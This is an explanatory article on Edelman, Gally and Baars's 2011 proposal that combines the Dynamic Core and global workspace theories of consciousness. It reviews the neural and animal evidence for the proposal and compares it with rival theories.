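# "Biology of Consciousness" (2011) by Gerald Edelman, Joseph Gally and Bernard Baars

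## Which two theories did the paper bring together?

*Biology of Consciousness* (2011) brought together two hypotheses about consciousness, the Dynamic Core and the global workspace. The Dynamic Core hypothesis traces experience to two-way signalling among areas of the cerebral cortex and the thalamus, a relay structure beneath it. The global workspace hypothesis reconciles the little that a person is conscious of at any moment with the vast contents of long-term memory. Gerald Edelman, Joseph Gally and Bernard Baars argue that the two hypotheses, though separate in origin, are closely related, and that this relationship allows a strictly biological account of subjective experience. They also think there is enough evidence to consider building a conscious artifact, a constructed, non-living thing that has experiences.

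Edelman worked in immunology before he studied the brain, and shared the 1972 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine with Rodney Porter for work on the structure of antibodies. He then studied how cells adhere to one another in the embryo, and spent more than three decades researching the brain, according to *Darwin's neuroscientist*, an obituary by a former colleague (Seth, 2014). Gally worked with him on degeneracy (different structures doing the same job) and reentry (ongoing two-way signalling between brain areas). Baars set out global workspace theory in his book *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* (1988), where he compared conscious mental events with closely similar unconscious ones.

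Edelman distinguished two kinds of consciousness. Primary consciousness is the experience of a single present scene, without language or an explicit sense of past and future. Higher-order consciousness is being conscious of being conscious, with the ability to narrate one's past and plan one's future, and it is richest in humans. Seeing a red cup on a table requires only primary consciousness, while thinking "that is the cup I bought last year" requires higher-order consciousness. The 2011 article is mainly about primary consciousness, as the reviewer at the blog Conscious Entities notes.

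### Neuronal group selection

The Dynamic Core grew out of a general theory of the brain that Edelman first published in 1978, the theory of neuronal group selection, or neural Darwinism. Edelman (1993) began his review of the theory in *Neural Darwinism* with the two observations that prompted it. The first is that individual nervous systems differ enormously in their fine structure, even within a species, and far more than an engineer could tolerate in a machine that had to work reliably. The second is that a newborn animal does not receive a world already sorted into objects and events. Brains seem to lack both the fixed circuits of a computer and its symbols with predefined meanings, yet animals behave sensibly.

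Edelman took the variation to be the material the brain works with, rather than noise for it to correct. In an interview for Web of Stories, an archive of recorded recollections, he explained that biology is so variable that the brain would have to make an unbelievably large number of corrections.

Edelman took his model from immunology. The immune system produces a huge variety of antibodies at random, and the invader's molecules, called antigens, select those that fit, as McGill University's *Tool Module* on neural Darwinism explains. This lets the body respond to a microbe it has never encountered. Edelman thought that brains come to recognise things in a similar way, by first generating many variant circuits and then amplifying those whose responses prove useful.

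What experience selects, on this theory, is the neuronal group, a collective of hundreds to thousands of strongly interconnected neurons. Edelman described three mechanisms.

The first, developmental selection, happens mostly before and soon after birth. Neurons divide, migrate, adhere, extend and withdraw fibres, and in some regions die in large numbers. This happens partly at random and partly under the influence of their own electrical activity, so genes do not dictate each connection. As a result, brain regions look much alike from one individual to the next, but each brain's finest wiring is unique. Edelman called this stock of variant groups of neurons the primary repertoire.

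Experiential selection then acts on existing connections. As an animal behaves, some populations of synapses (the junctions between neurons) grow stronger and others weaker, without major changes in anatomy. When similar signals arrive again, the circuits that responded well before are more likely to respond. These favoured circuits form the secondary repertoire. The third mechanism, reentry, synchronizes the selected groups in different areas.

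Without a programmer to tell the brain which responses are right, selection depends on built-in biases, which Edelman called values. He and his colleagues tried the idea out in Darwin III, a computer simulation of a stationary creature with one movable eye and a four-jointed arm. One of its values amounted to "seeing is better than not seeing". Whenever the centre of the retina received strong stimulation, the simulation strengthened the synapses that had just been active. After some experience with randomly moving objects, the eye followed them without being programmed to, and the arm learned to reach for them. Given eight trials with each of 55 objects, Darwin III separated the striped, bumpy ones from the rest. No two versions of it behaved identically, and with the value networks removed, its behaviour never settled into a useful pattern. Edelman conceded that the designers' choices of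 networks and stimuli could have unintentionally influenced the outcome.

Degeneracy explains how such a loose process can still produce dependable behaviour. In another Web of Stories interview, Edelman illustrated it with the genetic code, which has 61 code words for 20 amino acids, or roughly three for each. About 3<sup>100</sup> different genetic sequences can therefore specify the same protein of 100 amino acids. He and Gally saw the same pattern at practically every level of biology. In the brain, groups of neurons with different wiring can do the same work, so selection does not have to find a single correct circuit.

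Francis Crick mocked the theory in 1989 as "neural Edelmanism". Edelman himself pointed out a gap in the analogy with Darwinian evolution. In evolution the successful variants leave more offspring, whereas in the brain some synapses merely become stronger. He thought his critics had misunderstood selection, which in his view needs only variation and a way to amplify some of the variants. Whether to call that Darwinism seems largely a question of wording, but the theory also depends on the empirical claim that neuronal groups exist, and Edelman said it should be discarded if they did not.

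There is fairly good evidence that neurons act in groups. In adult monkeys, cutting a nerve or repeatedly stimulating the skin shifts the borders of the cortex's map of the body. The new borders are as sharp as the old ones, no more than one or two cells wide, although the fibres arriving from the thalamus spread much farther. If neurons competed individually, one would expect cells from the two sides to be mixed at the borders. In 1989, Gray and Singer recorded from the visual cortex of cats and found neighbouring neurons firing in a shared rhythm of about 40 cycles a second, but only while a moving bar was in view. The two results are weaker evidence for the rest of the theory, because neither shows that development had supplied a stock of variants from which experience then selected.

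### Reentry and feedback

Vision shows why the theory needs reentry. Different areas of the visual cortex specialise in colour, form and motion, and no single area seems to combine their results, yet a person sees one red ball rolling. Neuroscientists call this the binding problem. Edelman proposed that the areas continuously signal to one another in both directions through many parallel connections. Groups of neurons that respond to the same object at the same moment strengthen the links between them, and their activity becomes correlated in time.

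Reentry differs from feedback, though the two are easily confused. Edelman and Gally (2013), in *Reentry*, use "feedback" in the control engineer's sense, in which a device compares its actual output with the desired one and sends back a signal, proportional to the difference, along a fixed path. With a thermostat, for example, someone has set the target temperature, and the signal means only that the room is too hot or too cold. Reentry has no target and no preferred direction. Signals run both ways at once over many paths, and their meaning depends on the animal's experience. Feedback can only reduce a predefined error, but Edelman thought reentry could produce responses that neither brain area had before and settle conflicts between the two areas.

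According to Edelman and Gally, reentry requires two populations of excitatory neurons to stimulate each other at the same time, but an individual neuron does not need a return connection from the neuron it contacts. They add that other researchers use the terms "recurrent" or "recursive", or speak of "top-down" and "bottom-up" signals, for the same process.

In 1992, Tononi, Sporns and Edelman published a computer model with nine specialised areas in three streams, for form, colour and motion, and no supervising area. Reentrant connections between the areas allowed it to tell apart two or more objects in one scene, wherever they were. So reentry is enough to solve a simple version of the binding problem, though a simulation cannot show that brains solve it the same way.

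Observations of real brains support the argument, but only in part. The shared rhythms in cats also appear in both hemispheres at once, and they lose their correlation when surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres joining the two sides. This is direct evidence that long-range connections keep distant groups in time. Yet Edelman and Gally report that people born without an intact callosum are nearly normal, so this particular synchrony may matter less than the experiment suggests. By contrast, they consider the connections between cortex and thalamus crucial for survival, because these regulate arousal and let in most sensory input. Brain scans cannot show which way signals travel along the long tracts that join areas within one hemisphere. Researchers have traced the fibres directly in only a few of these tracts, and found that most but not all of them were two-way.

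### The original Dynamic Core hypothesis

Neuronal group selection is a theory of how brains categorise the world, but much of that categorising is unconscious, so Edelman needed a further theory to say which brain activity is conscious. He and Giulio Tononi, a colleague at the institute, developed the Dynamic Core hypothesis and presented it at length in their book *A Universe of Consciousness* (2000). According to Seth, Edelman was dissatisfied with the search for "neural correlates", brain activity that merely accompanies consciousness. He wanted to start from general properties of experience and find a neural process with matching properties, so that the process would help to explain the experience.

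Edelman and Tononi chose two properties of conscious experience, that it is integrated and that it is highly differentiated. It is integrated because a person experiences a scene as a whole and cannot choose to see the shape of a ball without its colour. It is differentiated because a person can, within a fraction of a second, enter any one of countless conscious states, each of which excludes all the others. In an abstract for the Swartz Foundation's *Toward Animal Models of Attention and Consciousness*, Tononi concluded that consciousness arises from interactions among groups of neurons that are specialised for different tasks yet function as a unit, and is not a property of brain cells as such.

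The Dynamic Core is the set of neurons, mostly in the thalamocortical system (the cortex, the thalamus and the connections between them), that interact through reentry at a given moment. It is a process and has no fixed location. A group of neurons can take part at one moment, then drop out and keep working without contributing to consciousness.

To make the idea precise, Tononi and Edelman needed to measure functional clustering and complexity. A functional cluster is a set of elements that interact much more strongly with one another than with anything outside the set, which gives the core a boundary. Complexity, in their technical sense, is high when the parts of a system behave differently from one another but the state of each part still depends on the states of the others. It is low when neurons fire independently, because they have no unity, and when they all fire in unison, because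 the system as a whole then has very few states available to it.

Anaesthesia may be an example of that last condition. The anaesthetic propofol makes slow electrical waves rise and fall together across large parts of the cortex. Edelman and Gally cite the argument that patients lose consciousness because this synchrony prevents different areas from doing different things. If so, coordination among brain areas is not enough for experience. The case fits the hypothesis well, but it is still an inference that the synchrony causes the loss of consciousness.

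### The original global workspace theory

Baars started from computer science and psychology. Baars, Geld and Kozma explain in *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex* (2021) that a global workspace in artificial intelligence is a fleeting memory shared by many specialised programs. The groups around Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, developed the design. Baars recalls in *Understanding MindBrain* that separate processors posted their hypotheses about a stimulus where the others could read them, then "voted" on which was best. Together they could solve problems that none of them could solve alone. Baars says his own part was to connect this idea to the evidence about consciousness, first in a 1983 chapter and then in the 1988 book.

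In his book *In the Theatre of Consciousness*, Baars (1997) uses many examples to ask why a brain that does so much unconsciously can be conscious of so little at once. People can hold about seven unrelated items in immediate memory, and only about four if they cannot rehearse them. Someone who hears two stories at once, one in each ear, can follow only one. Yet the unconscious brain runs many specialised processes in parallel. An educated English speaker understands about 100,000 words, each almost instantly and without any awareness of the search. In one study, people looked at 10,000 pictures for five seconds each, and the experimenter found no apparent upper limit on how many they could recognise afterwards.

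Baars proposed that the narrow stream of consciousness gives access to everything else in the mind. He compared the mind to a theatre. Attention is a spotlight that lights one spot on the stage of working memory, and whatever is in that spot is conscious. The audience in the dark is made up of specialized unconscious processes, which all receive the same message and use it in different ways. Other unconscious processes behind the scenes shape what appears on stage. The theatre has no inner observer who does the experiencing. The stage has to be small because only one consistent message at a time can usefully be sent to the whole audience.

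His most striking case comes from biofeedback. When experimenters play the electrical activity of a single motor neuron in the spinal cord to a person through headphones, that person can learn within half an hour to make the neuron fire in drum rolls, without knowing how. Being conscious of the result appears to be enough to recruit whatever unconscious machinery can control the neuron. To show that consciousness is also necessary, experimenters would have to compare this with feedback that the person did not notice.

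Baars based the theory on comparisons of that sort. His method, which he called contrastive analysis, was to find two mental events as alike as possible, one conscious and one not, and ask what differs. For example, after people silently say a word and let it fade, they can still recall it for about ten seconds although it is no longer conscious, so one can ask what being conscious of the word added. Another example involves combining words. Readers immediately understand "set" differently after "tennis" than after "tools". In 1997, Baars knew of no experiment in which people had combined two separate pieces of information in this way when the input was unconscious, and he concluded that such combining needs consciousness.

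The 1988 version was a psychological theory. Baars and colleagues stress that it made no claim about the cortex's role in consciousness, so it did not specify which neurons might form the workspace.

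## How does the paper combine them, and how does it differ from other theories?

The Dynamic Core hypothesis identifies the neurons that form the workspace, which Baars's 1988 theory did not. As Conscious Entities summarises the 2011 proposal, the workspace consists of changing groups of neurons in the cortex and thalamus that are far apart but linked by reentry. Baars's theory in turn explains how the few things a person is conscious of at once can give access to long-term memory and to many unconscious skills. In *Global Workspace Dynamics* (2013), Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy called their updated workspace theory a specific version of the Dynamic Core hypothesis.

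### From a sound to a tiger

In *What Makes You Uniquely "You"?*, a 2009 interview with the journalist Susan Kruglinski, Edelman imagined two animals at dusk. The wind shifts, and there is a whooshing sound like one a tiger might make in the grass. One animal only receives the signals and stays put. The other is conscious, integrates the signals into the image of a tiger, and runs. Edelman told this story to explain why consciousness evolved, but it can also illustrate the joint account, with some details added from other writing by him and Baars.

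The animal's ears, eyes and body send signals to its brain. Signals from every sense except smell reach the cortex through the thalamus. In the cortex, separate groups of neurons respond to the sound, its direction and the fading light, but none of these signals identifies a tiger.

Reentry links the scattered groups with one another and with memory. In a 2003 paper quoted in Closer to Truth's *Edelman's Neural Darwinism and Reentrant Neural Circuitry*, Edelman placed the systems that categorise perceptions towards the back of the brain, and the memory that records the value of those categories further forward. Because signals travel both ways between them, a noise in the grass can call up what such noises have meant before.

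The signals might still fit more than one scene, such as a tiger or just the wind. Edelman and Gally describe how reentrant networks can settle such conflicts. Groups of neurons whose signals fit the same scene excite one another and inhibit groups whose signals fit a different one, until one set dominates without a controller having to select it. Something similar seems to happen in binocular rivalry, when each eye receives a different picture and the viewer sees first one and then the other.

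Information about the tiger then becomes available to the systems that move the legs, recall hiding places and prepare the body for flight. Baars and colleagues compare this broadcast to a fire alarm, which goes to everyone because nobody can know in advance who will have to act. Each person then uses local knowledge to interpret it. Almost all connections between the cortex and thalamus run both ways, so the receiving areas can also signal back to the source, as a fire department might trace a general alarm and then deal with the people at the fire.

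Baars and colleagues say a broadcast lasts about 100 to 200 milliseconds, and Edelman wrote in 2003 that the core integrates its inputs in less than half a second. By then the animal has moved, new signals are arriving from its body and surroundings, and another state of the core replaces the last. The animal may now be conscious of a gap between the trees.

The story is a better argument for integration than for the need for consciousness. An animal could flee from a familiar sound by habit. Edelman accepted that reflexes pull a finger off a hot stove before the person feels pain, and Baars and colleagues suggested in 2021 that people may have an unconscious snake detector. The advantage of consciousness would therefore have to come in new or ambiguous situations, where the animal must combine cues it has never combined before. Baars thought consciousness was necessary in such situations.

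### Why there is one focus at a time

Vertebrates appear to attend to one thing at a time, even though it would seem useful for an animal to think separately about several sources of food at once. According to Conscious Entities, "Biology of Consciousness" relates this limit to there being only one Dynamic Core. It also suggests that being able to send one piece of information quickly to many subsystems could make up for the limit.

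The reviewer suspects that the benefit has more to do with action, because an animal may be able to process two inputs at once but cannot run in two directions. These explanations are compatible, since a workspace that sends one message to every subsystem would also help the subsystems act on one plan.

Neither explanation shows why the brain could not have two cores, each with its own audience. Baars and colleagues gave a more mechanical reason in 2013. Global broadcasts interfere with one another, so only one can occur in any period of 100 to 200 milliseconds, and a conscious moment can hold only one to four unrelated items. They called this small capacity a possible "biological price to pay for global access", but conceded that nobody had yet satisfactorily explained its function.

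On the joint account, linked changes in the core produce a coherent flow of discriminations from one moment to the next, which could be the stream of consciousness. This is the reviewer's main objection to the account. The reviewer does not see how selection without central control would produce anything so intelligible, since Darwinian evolution led to many diverging species rather than one coherent line of development.

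In Edelman's theory, the dynamic core's next state depends on its last one, on memory, and on a world that mostly changes gradually, so successive scenes should usually be related. Edelman and Gally add that competition between reentrant circuits can contribute to the continuity of brain function over time. This seems enough to explain why conscious scenes don't change at random, but it explains much less well how someone follows a proof for ten minutes, rejecting the thoughts that lead nowhere.

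### Evidence from damage and anaesthesia

A person can lose large amounts of cortex and remain conscious. Edelman told Kruglinski that people without a visual cortex are blind and people without an auditory cortex are deaf, but both are conscious. According to lecture slides from the Collège de France, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield removed massive amounts of cortex from patients without abolishing consciousness. Much of the cortex therefore seems to affect what people are conscious of, rather than whether they are conscious. Some researchers believe that even babies born with very little cortex are conscious because they still have a midbrain, but Edelman thought this unlikely.

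Damage to the thalamus can be more serious. Karen Ann Quinlan entered a permanent vegetative state after a reaction to drugs and alcohol, and her autopsy showed massive loss in the thalamus but little in the cortex. Baars argues in *Why it must be consciousness* that the critical site is probably the intralaminar nuclei, which together are about the size of a pencil eraser in each half of the brain. Damage to these nuclei on both sides abolishes waking consciousness, and the only other site he knew of where damage does this was the reticular formation in the brainstem.

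The 2011 paper also gives these nuclei a crucial role, according to Conscious Entities. Their fibres spread to all areas of the cortex, which suggests that the connection between thalamus and cortex is what matters. This inference calls for caution, because a part can be necessary for consciousness without producing it, just as a radio needs its plug to play music. Edelman told Kruglinski that the vegetative state does not show that consciousness is in the thalamus.

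It is also uncertain whether damage to these nuclei is enough. Neuroscience News' *Rewriting the Brain Pathway for Consciousness* reports that in 2018, University of Iowa researchers compared the locations of thalamic strokes with how conscious the patients were in the first 12 hours. Arousal was worse after damage near two of the intralaminar nuclei, but also after damage to the midbrain and the posterior hypothalamus. The strokes that severely impaired arousal extended into the brainstem. *Thalamus and consciousness*, a systematic review of 20 years of research, found that researchers still disagree about which thalamic nuclei are most important. The case for the thalamocortical system as a whole is therefore stronger than for the intralaminar nuclei in particular.

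Anaesthesia disrupts the system temporarily. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neural mechanism of conscious perception for potential clinical applications* that propofol and isoflurane greatly reduce firing in the thalamus, so signals from the senses do not reach the cortex. Neurons in the cortex also fire less and fall into slow, synchronised waves. Brain injuries show a similar pattern. Patients in a minimally conscious state, who have some awareness, are less likely to have thalamic damage than patients in a vegetative state, and they keep more of the long-range connections between cortex and thalamus.

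Researchers can also test these connections by applying a magnetic pulse to one part of the cortex and recording the electrical response in another. Baars and colleagues report that this method distinguishes waking from sleep and coma. All of this evidence fits the joint account, but it would also fit almost any theory in which consciousness depends on communication between distant brain areas. Anaesthetics and injuries change so much at once that it is hard to tell which change matters for consciousness.

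### Recordings from the human thalamus

People who are awake throughout an experiment provide a more specific test, because only the content of their experience changes. In a 2025 experiment published in *Science*, Zepeng Fang and colleagues studied five men who already had electrodes in their brains as part of treatment for severe headaches (Dolan, 2025, *Neuroscientists identify key gatekeeper of human consciousness*). A pattern appeared briefly to one side of a central point, sometimes at the edge of visibility, and on some trials nothing appeared. The men then moved their eyes to show whether they had seen it.

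Fang's team matched the eye movements for seen and unseen patterns, so that a difference in brain activity would not simply reflect a difference in the response. They recorded from the prefrontal cortex and from the intralaminar, medial and ventral nuclei of the thalamus.

When the men saw the pattern, activity was stronger in the intralaminar and medial nuclei than in the ventral nuclei or prefrontal cortex, and began earlier, at around 200 milliseconds. According to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Key Brain Gateway to Conscious Perception Identified*, a slow rhythm of 2 to 8 cycles a second in these nuclei drove brief synchrony with the prefrontal cortex. From this circuit's activity, the researchers could more accurately decode whether a man had seen the pattern than they could decode its contrast or the direction of his eye movement. Dolan adds that on trials where the man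 saw the pattern, the nuclei were already more synchronised before it appeared.

This is good evidence that the thalamus takes part in conscious perception and does more than keep the brain awake. It is weaker evidence for reentry, because Fang and colleagues describe a gate in the thalamus that modulates the prefrontal cortex, whereas reentry requires each population to excite the other at the same time. They also did not record from visual cortex, where on the joint account much of the winning coalition for a visual pattern should be. In Scientific American's *Scientists Identify a Brain Structure That Filters Consciousness*, the neuroscientist Liad Mudrik also cautioned that the task may have tracked attention to the pattern instead of the experience of it.

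Other recordings make it less likely that the result is specific to five men or to one kind of image. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a review of recordings made inside the human brain, describes an experiment in which the intralaminar thalamus responded differently to barely visible faces when people reported seeing them. *Subcortical correlates of consciousness with human single neuron recordings* reports a similar result for touch. Patients who were awake during surgery said whether they had felt a faint stimulus on the palm, and the activity of individual neurons in the thalamus varied with their answers.

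These experiments are correlational, but electrical stimulation can show whether the thalamus affects experience. In *Electrophysiological Brain Connectivity and Subjective States Evoked by Electrical Stimulation*, Pantis, Togo and colleagues (2026) stimulated the middle of the thalamus in patients with epilepsy. Stimulation at 50 pulses a second changed the conscious experience of 11 of 12 patients. They targeted an area in or near the mediodorsal nucleus, so this is also evidence that the thalamus's role in experience isn't limited to the intralaminar nuclei.

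### The neuronal workspace and the prefrontal cortex

In their 2011 abstract, Edelman and colleagues announce only a comparison of the Dynamic Core with the global workspace. The comparisons here with rival theories draw on later work, some of it by Baars.

The closest rival is the global neuronal workspace theory of Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux, which also developed from Baars's theory. Dehaene and Changeux (2011) distinguish the state of consciousness, which ranges from coma to full wakefulness, from conscious access to a particular thing, such as a red light. Their model is mainly about access. *Reflective analysis on empirical theories in consciousness* explains that the model gives a special role to the prefrontal, parietal and cingulate areas of the cortex. When activity that represents a stimulus passes a threshold, signals passing back and forth among these areas set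 off a sudden, widespread "ignition", and the person becomes conscious of the stimulus.

Both theories involve competition, two-way signalling and broadcasting, but they differ in how much they depend on the front of the brain. Baars and colleagues proposed in 2013 that a broadcast can begin anywhere in the cortex and thalamus. The sight of a single star might begin in the first visual area of the cortex, and the feeling of having a word on the tip of one's tongue might begin in the prefrontal cortex.

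Raccah and colleagues reviewed experiments with direct electrical stimulation and concluded that the prefrontal cortex does not support consciousness. In 2021, Baars and colleagues replied that it does take part, but denied that global workspace theory makes it essential for conscious vision. They pointed out that neurons in one prefrontal region respond within about 60 milliseconds of a stimulus, while visual consciousness emerges after about 300. However, a response so long before the experience could equally belong to unconscious processing.

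Baars can accommodate both posterior and prefrontal results because he makes the location flexible, but this also makes his version harder to refute by finding consciousness-related activity in one place or its absence in another. One clearer prediction concerns the direction of signaling. Each conscious event should have a main source that sends its content to many receivers, which then signal back.

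### Integrated information and recurrent processing

Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory grew out of his work with Edelman on the Dynamic Core. It keeps their two starting points, that experience is integrated and that it is highly differentiated. Tononi then identified consciousness with a system's capacity to integrate information, which he measures with a quantity called phi. Phi is the amount of information the parts of a system integrate across its weakest link, the division across which they affect each other least. A system made of two independent halves has a phi of zero, however complicated each half is.

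Tononi's theory does not require a broadcast. Under his theory, a system with high phi could in principle be conscious without sending any message to memory, speech or action. The joint account, by contrast, makes the availability of content to other systems central. Baars and colleagues also note that phi is less directional than their own theory, in which signals spread from a source to receivers.

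Victor Lamme's theory is closer to Edelman's half of the account, since it is also about reentry, which Lamme calls recurrent processing. The review *Consciousness in humans and non-human animals* also groups Edelman with Lamme, following a scheme by the philosopher Ned Block. Block divides theories into those that identify consciousness with a biological process, those that require higher-order thought, and those based on a global workspace or integrated information. The 2011 paper fits the first and third classes, because in its account the brain uses a biological process to implement a global workspace.

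Lamme, by contrast, thinks that recurrent processing among sensory areas can be enough for experience. Suppose that signals about a face pass back and forth among a person's visual areas but never reach the systems for memory, decision or speech. The person may still see the face on Lamme's theory, but the joint account holds that it has not entered consciousness. This disagreement is hard to settle by experiment because the person could not report seeing the face.

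Baars sees more agreement than this. In 2013, he and his colleagues called the current theories that combine local and global activity "strikingly similar", and were unsure whether major differences would emerge. In 2021, Baars and colleagues went further and argued that the theories of Edelman, Tononi, Dehaene and several others "converge well". That is a fair description of the brain systems involved, since all the theories emphasise integrated activity in the cortex and thalamus. It is much less persuasive about what makes this activity conscious, because one theory requires global access and another does not.

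### The 2025 adversarial test

Supporters of the neuronal workspace and integrated information theories have made conflicting predictions. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, the Cogitate Consortium (2025) tested these predictions with an experiment that supporters of both theories had helped design. The consortium showed 256 people clearly visible faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. It recorded their brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging, magnetoencephalography (which detects the brain's magnetic fields) and, in patients with epilepsy, electrodes inside the skull.

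Some of each theory's predictions held. Visual areas and part of the frontal cortex carried information about what people were seeing, and activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the image did. But the consortium did not find the sustained synchrony within the posterior cortex that integrated information theory predicted. It also generally did not find the second ignition that the neuronal workspace theory predicted would occur when the image disappeared, and the prefrontal cortex carried little information about some features of what people saw.

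The workspace predictions that failed came from Dehaene and Changeux's version, which emphasizes prefrontal ignition. The joint account allows a visual experience to arise mainly from posterior areas, so weak prefrontal signals would not count heavily against it. The predictions also concerned the cortex, whereas the joint account is about loops between cortex and thalamus. Every image was easy to see, so the experiment did not compare seen stimuli with unseen ones, as Baars's method requires. The consortium did find brief synchrony between frontal and early visual areas, which would be expected if they exchange signals in both directions, but synchrony alone cannot show that they do.

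## Which animals does the account make conscious?

The 2011 paper makes only a modest claim about animals. Its abstract mentions none, but according to Conscious Entities, the paper implies that one can reasonably assume other vertebrates share primary consciousness, at least to some degree. That would include fish, amphibians, reptiles and birds as well as mammals. The degree could vary widely, so a trout might have a less rich experience than a dog, or so little experience that it hardly counts as conscious.

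The grounds for counting other animals as conscious seem to be anatomical. Edelman and colleagues trace experience to activity in the thalamocortical system, which does not depend on language. White (2016) reports their view that nobody can explain human consciousness without a broader theory of the vertebrate brain. If human experience comes from the way vertebrate brains work, other vertebrates are natural candidates. But vertebrates differ greatly in how much of a thalamocortical system they have, and fish have nothing like a mammal's cortex. Edelman was more specific about particular animals elsewhere.

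### Dogs, chimpanzees and people

Edelman told Kruglinski in 2009 that he was always surprised when neuroscientists questioned whether a dog or a lion was conscious. A dog's brain is organised much like a person's, its eyelids flutter during dreaming sleep, and it acts as if it is conscious. A lioness about to attack an antelope pictures its size and speed and plans her jump. Edelman counted this as primary consciousness, because the plan concerns only the scene in front of her.

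Edelman thought a dog could not go much further than this. If someone kicks a dog, it may bite or run away the next time it sees that person, but it doesn't plot revenge in the meantime. The dog has long-term memory, but no words or other symbols with which to turn its memories into a story. He offered no experiment to support this, and a dog that brooded would look much like one that didn't until it acted.

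In Edelman's view, higher-order consciousness requires semantic abilities, the use of symbols to stand for things. In the 2003 paper that Closer to Truth quotes, he gave chimpanzees as an example of animals with these abilities and some higher-order consciousness. Humans have it in its richest form because only they have true language, with syntax as well as meaning.

### When the circuits evolved

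In *A theory of consciousness*, an interview recorded in July 2005, Edelman described the change in the brain that he thought had made primary consciousness possible. Separate nuclei of the thalamus handle sight, hearing and touch. They exchange signals with the cortex but not with one another, and the reticular nucleus, which surrounds them, can inhibit some more than others. At some point in evolution, these circuits grew greatly in number and variety. Reentry could then link perception with value-laden memory. An animal with these links could make an enormous number of discriminations that other animals could not.

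Edelman gave slightly different dates for the expansion. In 2003 he placed it around the time reptiles gave rise to mammals and then to birds. In 2005 he suggested 250 or perhaps 225 million years ago, and added that he couldn't be exact. In 2009 he said it probably happened about 250 million years ago, when a group of reptiles called therapsids gave rise to both birds and mammals.

This family tree is wrong. Therapsids belong to the line that led to mammals, while birds descend from a different line, along with the living reptiles. Feinberg and Mallatt (2013), in *The evolutionary and genetic origins of consciousness in the Cambrian Period*, date the split to about 315 million years ago. The two lines had therefore been separate for 65 to 90 million years by the date Edelman proposed for the expansion, so no single expansion could have given the circuits to both.

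If the circuits evolved twice, mammals and birds could both be conscious while lizards and crocodiles are not, and Edelman could keep his date for mammals. But birds would not have inherited consciousness from an ancestor they share with humans, so the case for bird consciousness would have to depend more on evidence from birds themselves. It would also mean that consciousness can evolve in more than one way, which makes it harder to rule out consciousness in an animal just because it is distantly related to humans.

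Alternatively, the common ancestor may already have had the circuits. Consciousness would then be at least 315 million years old, and lizards, snakes and crocodiles should have it too, unless their ancestors lost it. (Turtles are a harder case, because some evidence suggests that they branched off before the split.) This would substantially change Edelman's account. In 2005 he included a lizard, along with a dog and a table, among his examples of things whose consciousness people could argue about for ever.

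Edelman spoke of existing circuits expanding, and in 2013 Edelman and Gally described reentry as ubiquitous in the vertebrate telencephalon, the part of the forebrain that includes the cortex in mammals. The common ancestor may therefore have had modest reentrant loops that later grew separately in the two lineages. This seems the most plausible version, but it makes the origin of consciousness depend on how much reentry is enough, and none of these statements gives a threshold.

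### The inference from humans to other mammals

Edelman argued in 2005 that people accept one another as conscious because they have similar nervous systems and can compare their experiences in language. Other animals can provide only the first of these as evidence. On his theory, an animal with only primary consciousness could not report its experiences even to itself, because it has no concept of a self. Researchers therefore have to use behaviour instead of reports, along with similarities in brain anatomy and activity.

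In *On the difficulty of distinguishing between conscious brain functions in humans and other mammals*, Baars (2000) pointed out that the anatomy, chemistry and electrical activity of the alert brain are strikingly similar across mammals. When a mammal is awake, activity in its cortex and thalamus is fast, widespread and low in amplitude, and it changes with what the animal is doing. Baars argued that all mammals also need to be alert and to perceive consciously for the goal-directed behaviour that keeps them alive. He thought that differences in the size of the neocortex, the layered outer part of the mammalian brain, were irrelevant to whether an animal had this basic kind of consciousness.

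The claim about behaviour is the weakest part, because it assumes that unconscious processes could not produce the same behaviour. But the inference doesn't depend on any one similarity. Someone who accepts that the thalamocortical system produces experience in humans would need a special reason to deny that a dog's does the same. In more distant species, some of the similarities disappear, and the inference then requires knowing which ones matter.

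### Birds

Birds have no layered neocortex, but according to *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* (2019), they do have forebrain areas that receive signals from many senses, relay nuclei in the thalamus, and a reticular nucleus like the one in Edelman's account. Birds also pass between waking, dreaming sleep and deep sleep with the same broad changes in brain activity as mammals. The article adds that some typical features of the mammalian cortex are probably dispensable, since smell works without a relay in the thalamus.

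The most direct evidence comes from crows. *Conscious birds* (Maldarelli and Güntürkün, 2025) reviews experiments in which Andreas Nieder and colleagues trained crows to report, after a short delay, whether they had seen a visual stimulus. On some trials nothing appeared. On others the stimulus varied in intensity, and at the threshold of visibility the crows detected it only about half the time. This let the researchers separate what was on the screen from what the bird reported.

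Nieder's group recorded from individual neurons in the nidopallium caudolaterale, an area that functions in birds much like the prefrontal cortex in mammals. The neurons' activity matched the crow's report, whether or not there had been a stimulus. When the crow reported seeing nothing, the neurons were silent. In a second study with the same task, the group found two populations of neurons in this area, one that responded to the stimulus and another that responded to its absence.

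These results show that activity in a crow's brain can follow the bird's judgement instead of the physical stimulus. It is less clear that they reveal an experience. A neuron that fires for "nothing there" looks more like part of a decision than part of a visual scene, and the crows had learned that both answers mattered. Maldarelli and Güntürkün accept that the neuronal workspace, recurrent processing and integrated information theories could each explain the recordings. Under integrated information theory, for example, the activity might only be processing for the task. *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, the introduction to a November 2025 journal issue, likewise concludes that the bird data do not favour one theory over another.

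Pigeons provide another kind of evidence. When they watch flashing spots that people could see as moving either sideways or up and down, their reports alternate between the two, although the spots don't change. This resembles the competition between scenes that Edelman and Gally attribute to reentry. However, researchers have found such switching in animals as distantly related as insects, so it is good evidence of consciousness in pigeons only if it is also good evidence of consciousness in insects.

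How well the joint account fits birds depends on how literally one takes the word "cortex". The area that Nieder's group recorded from has no cortical layers, which suggests that consciousness does not require them. *The conscious crow* (2021) cautions against that conclusion, because the sensory areas of the bird forebrain do have cortex-like layers and columns, and experience might depend on those. It also points out that Baars's theory never explicitly required a cortical architecture. A workspace needs a core of well-connected hubs that can exchange signals with many specialised areas, and the pigeon forebrain is wired this way. Baars's half of the account therefore extends to birds quite naturally. Edelman's half does too, if reentry between the thalamus and other forebrain areas can do the same job without a mammalian cortex. The crow experiments do not test this, since they show activity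 in one area and not an exchange between areas.

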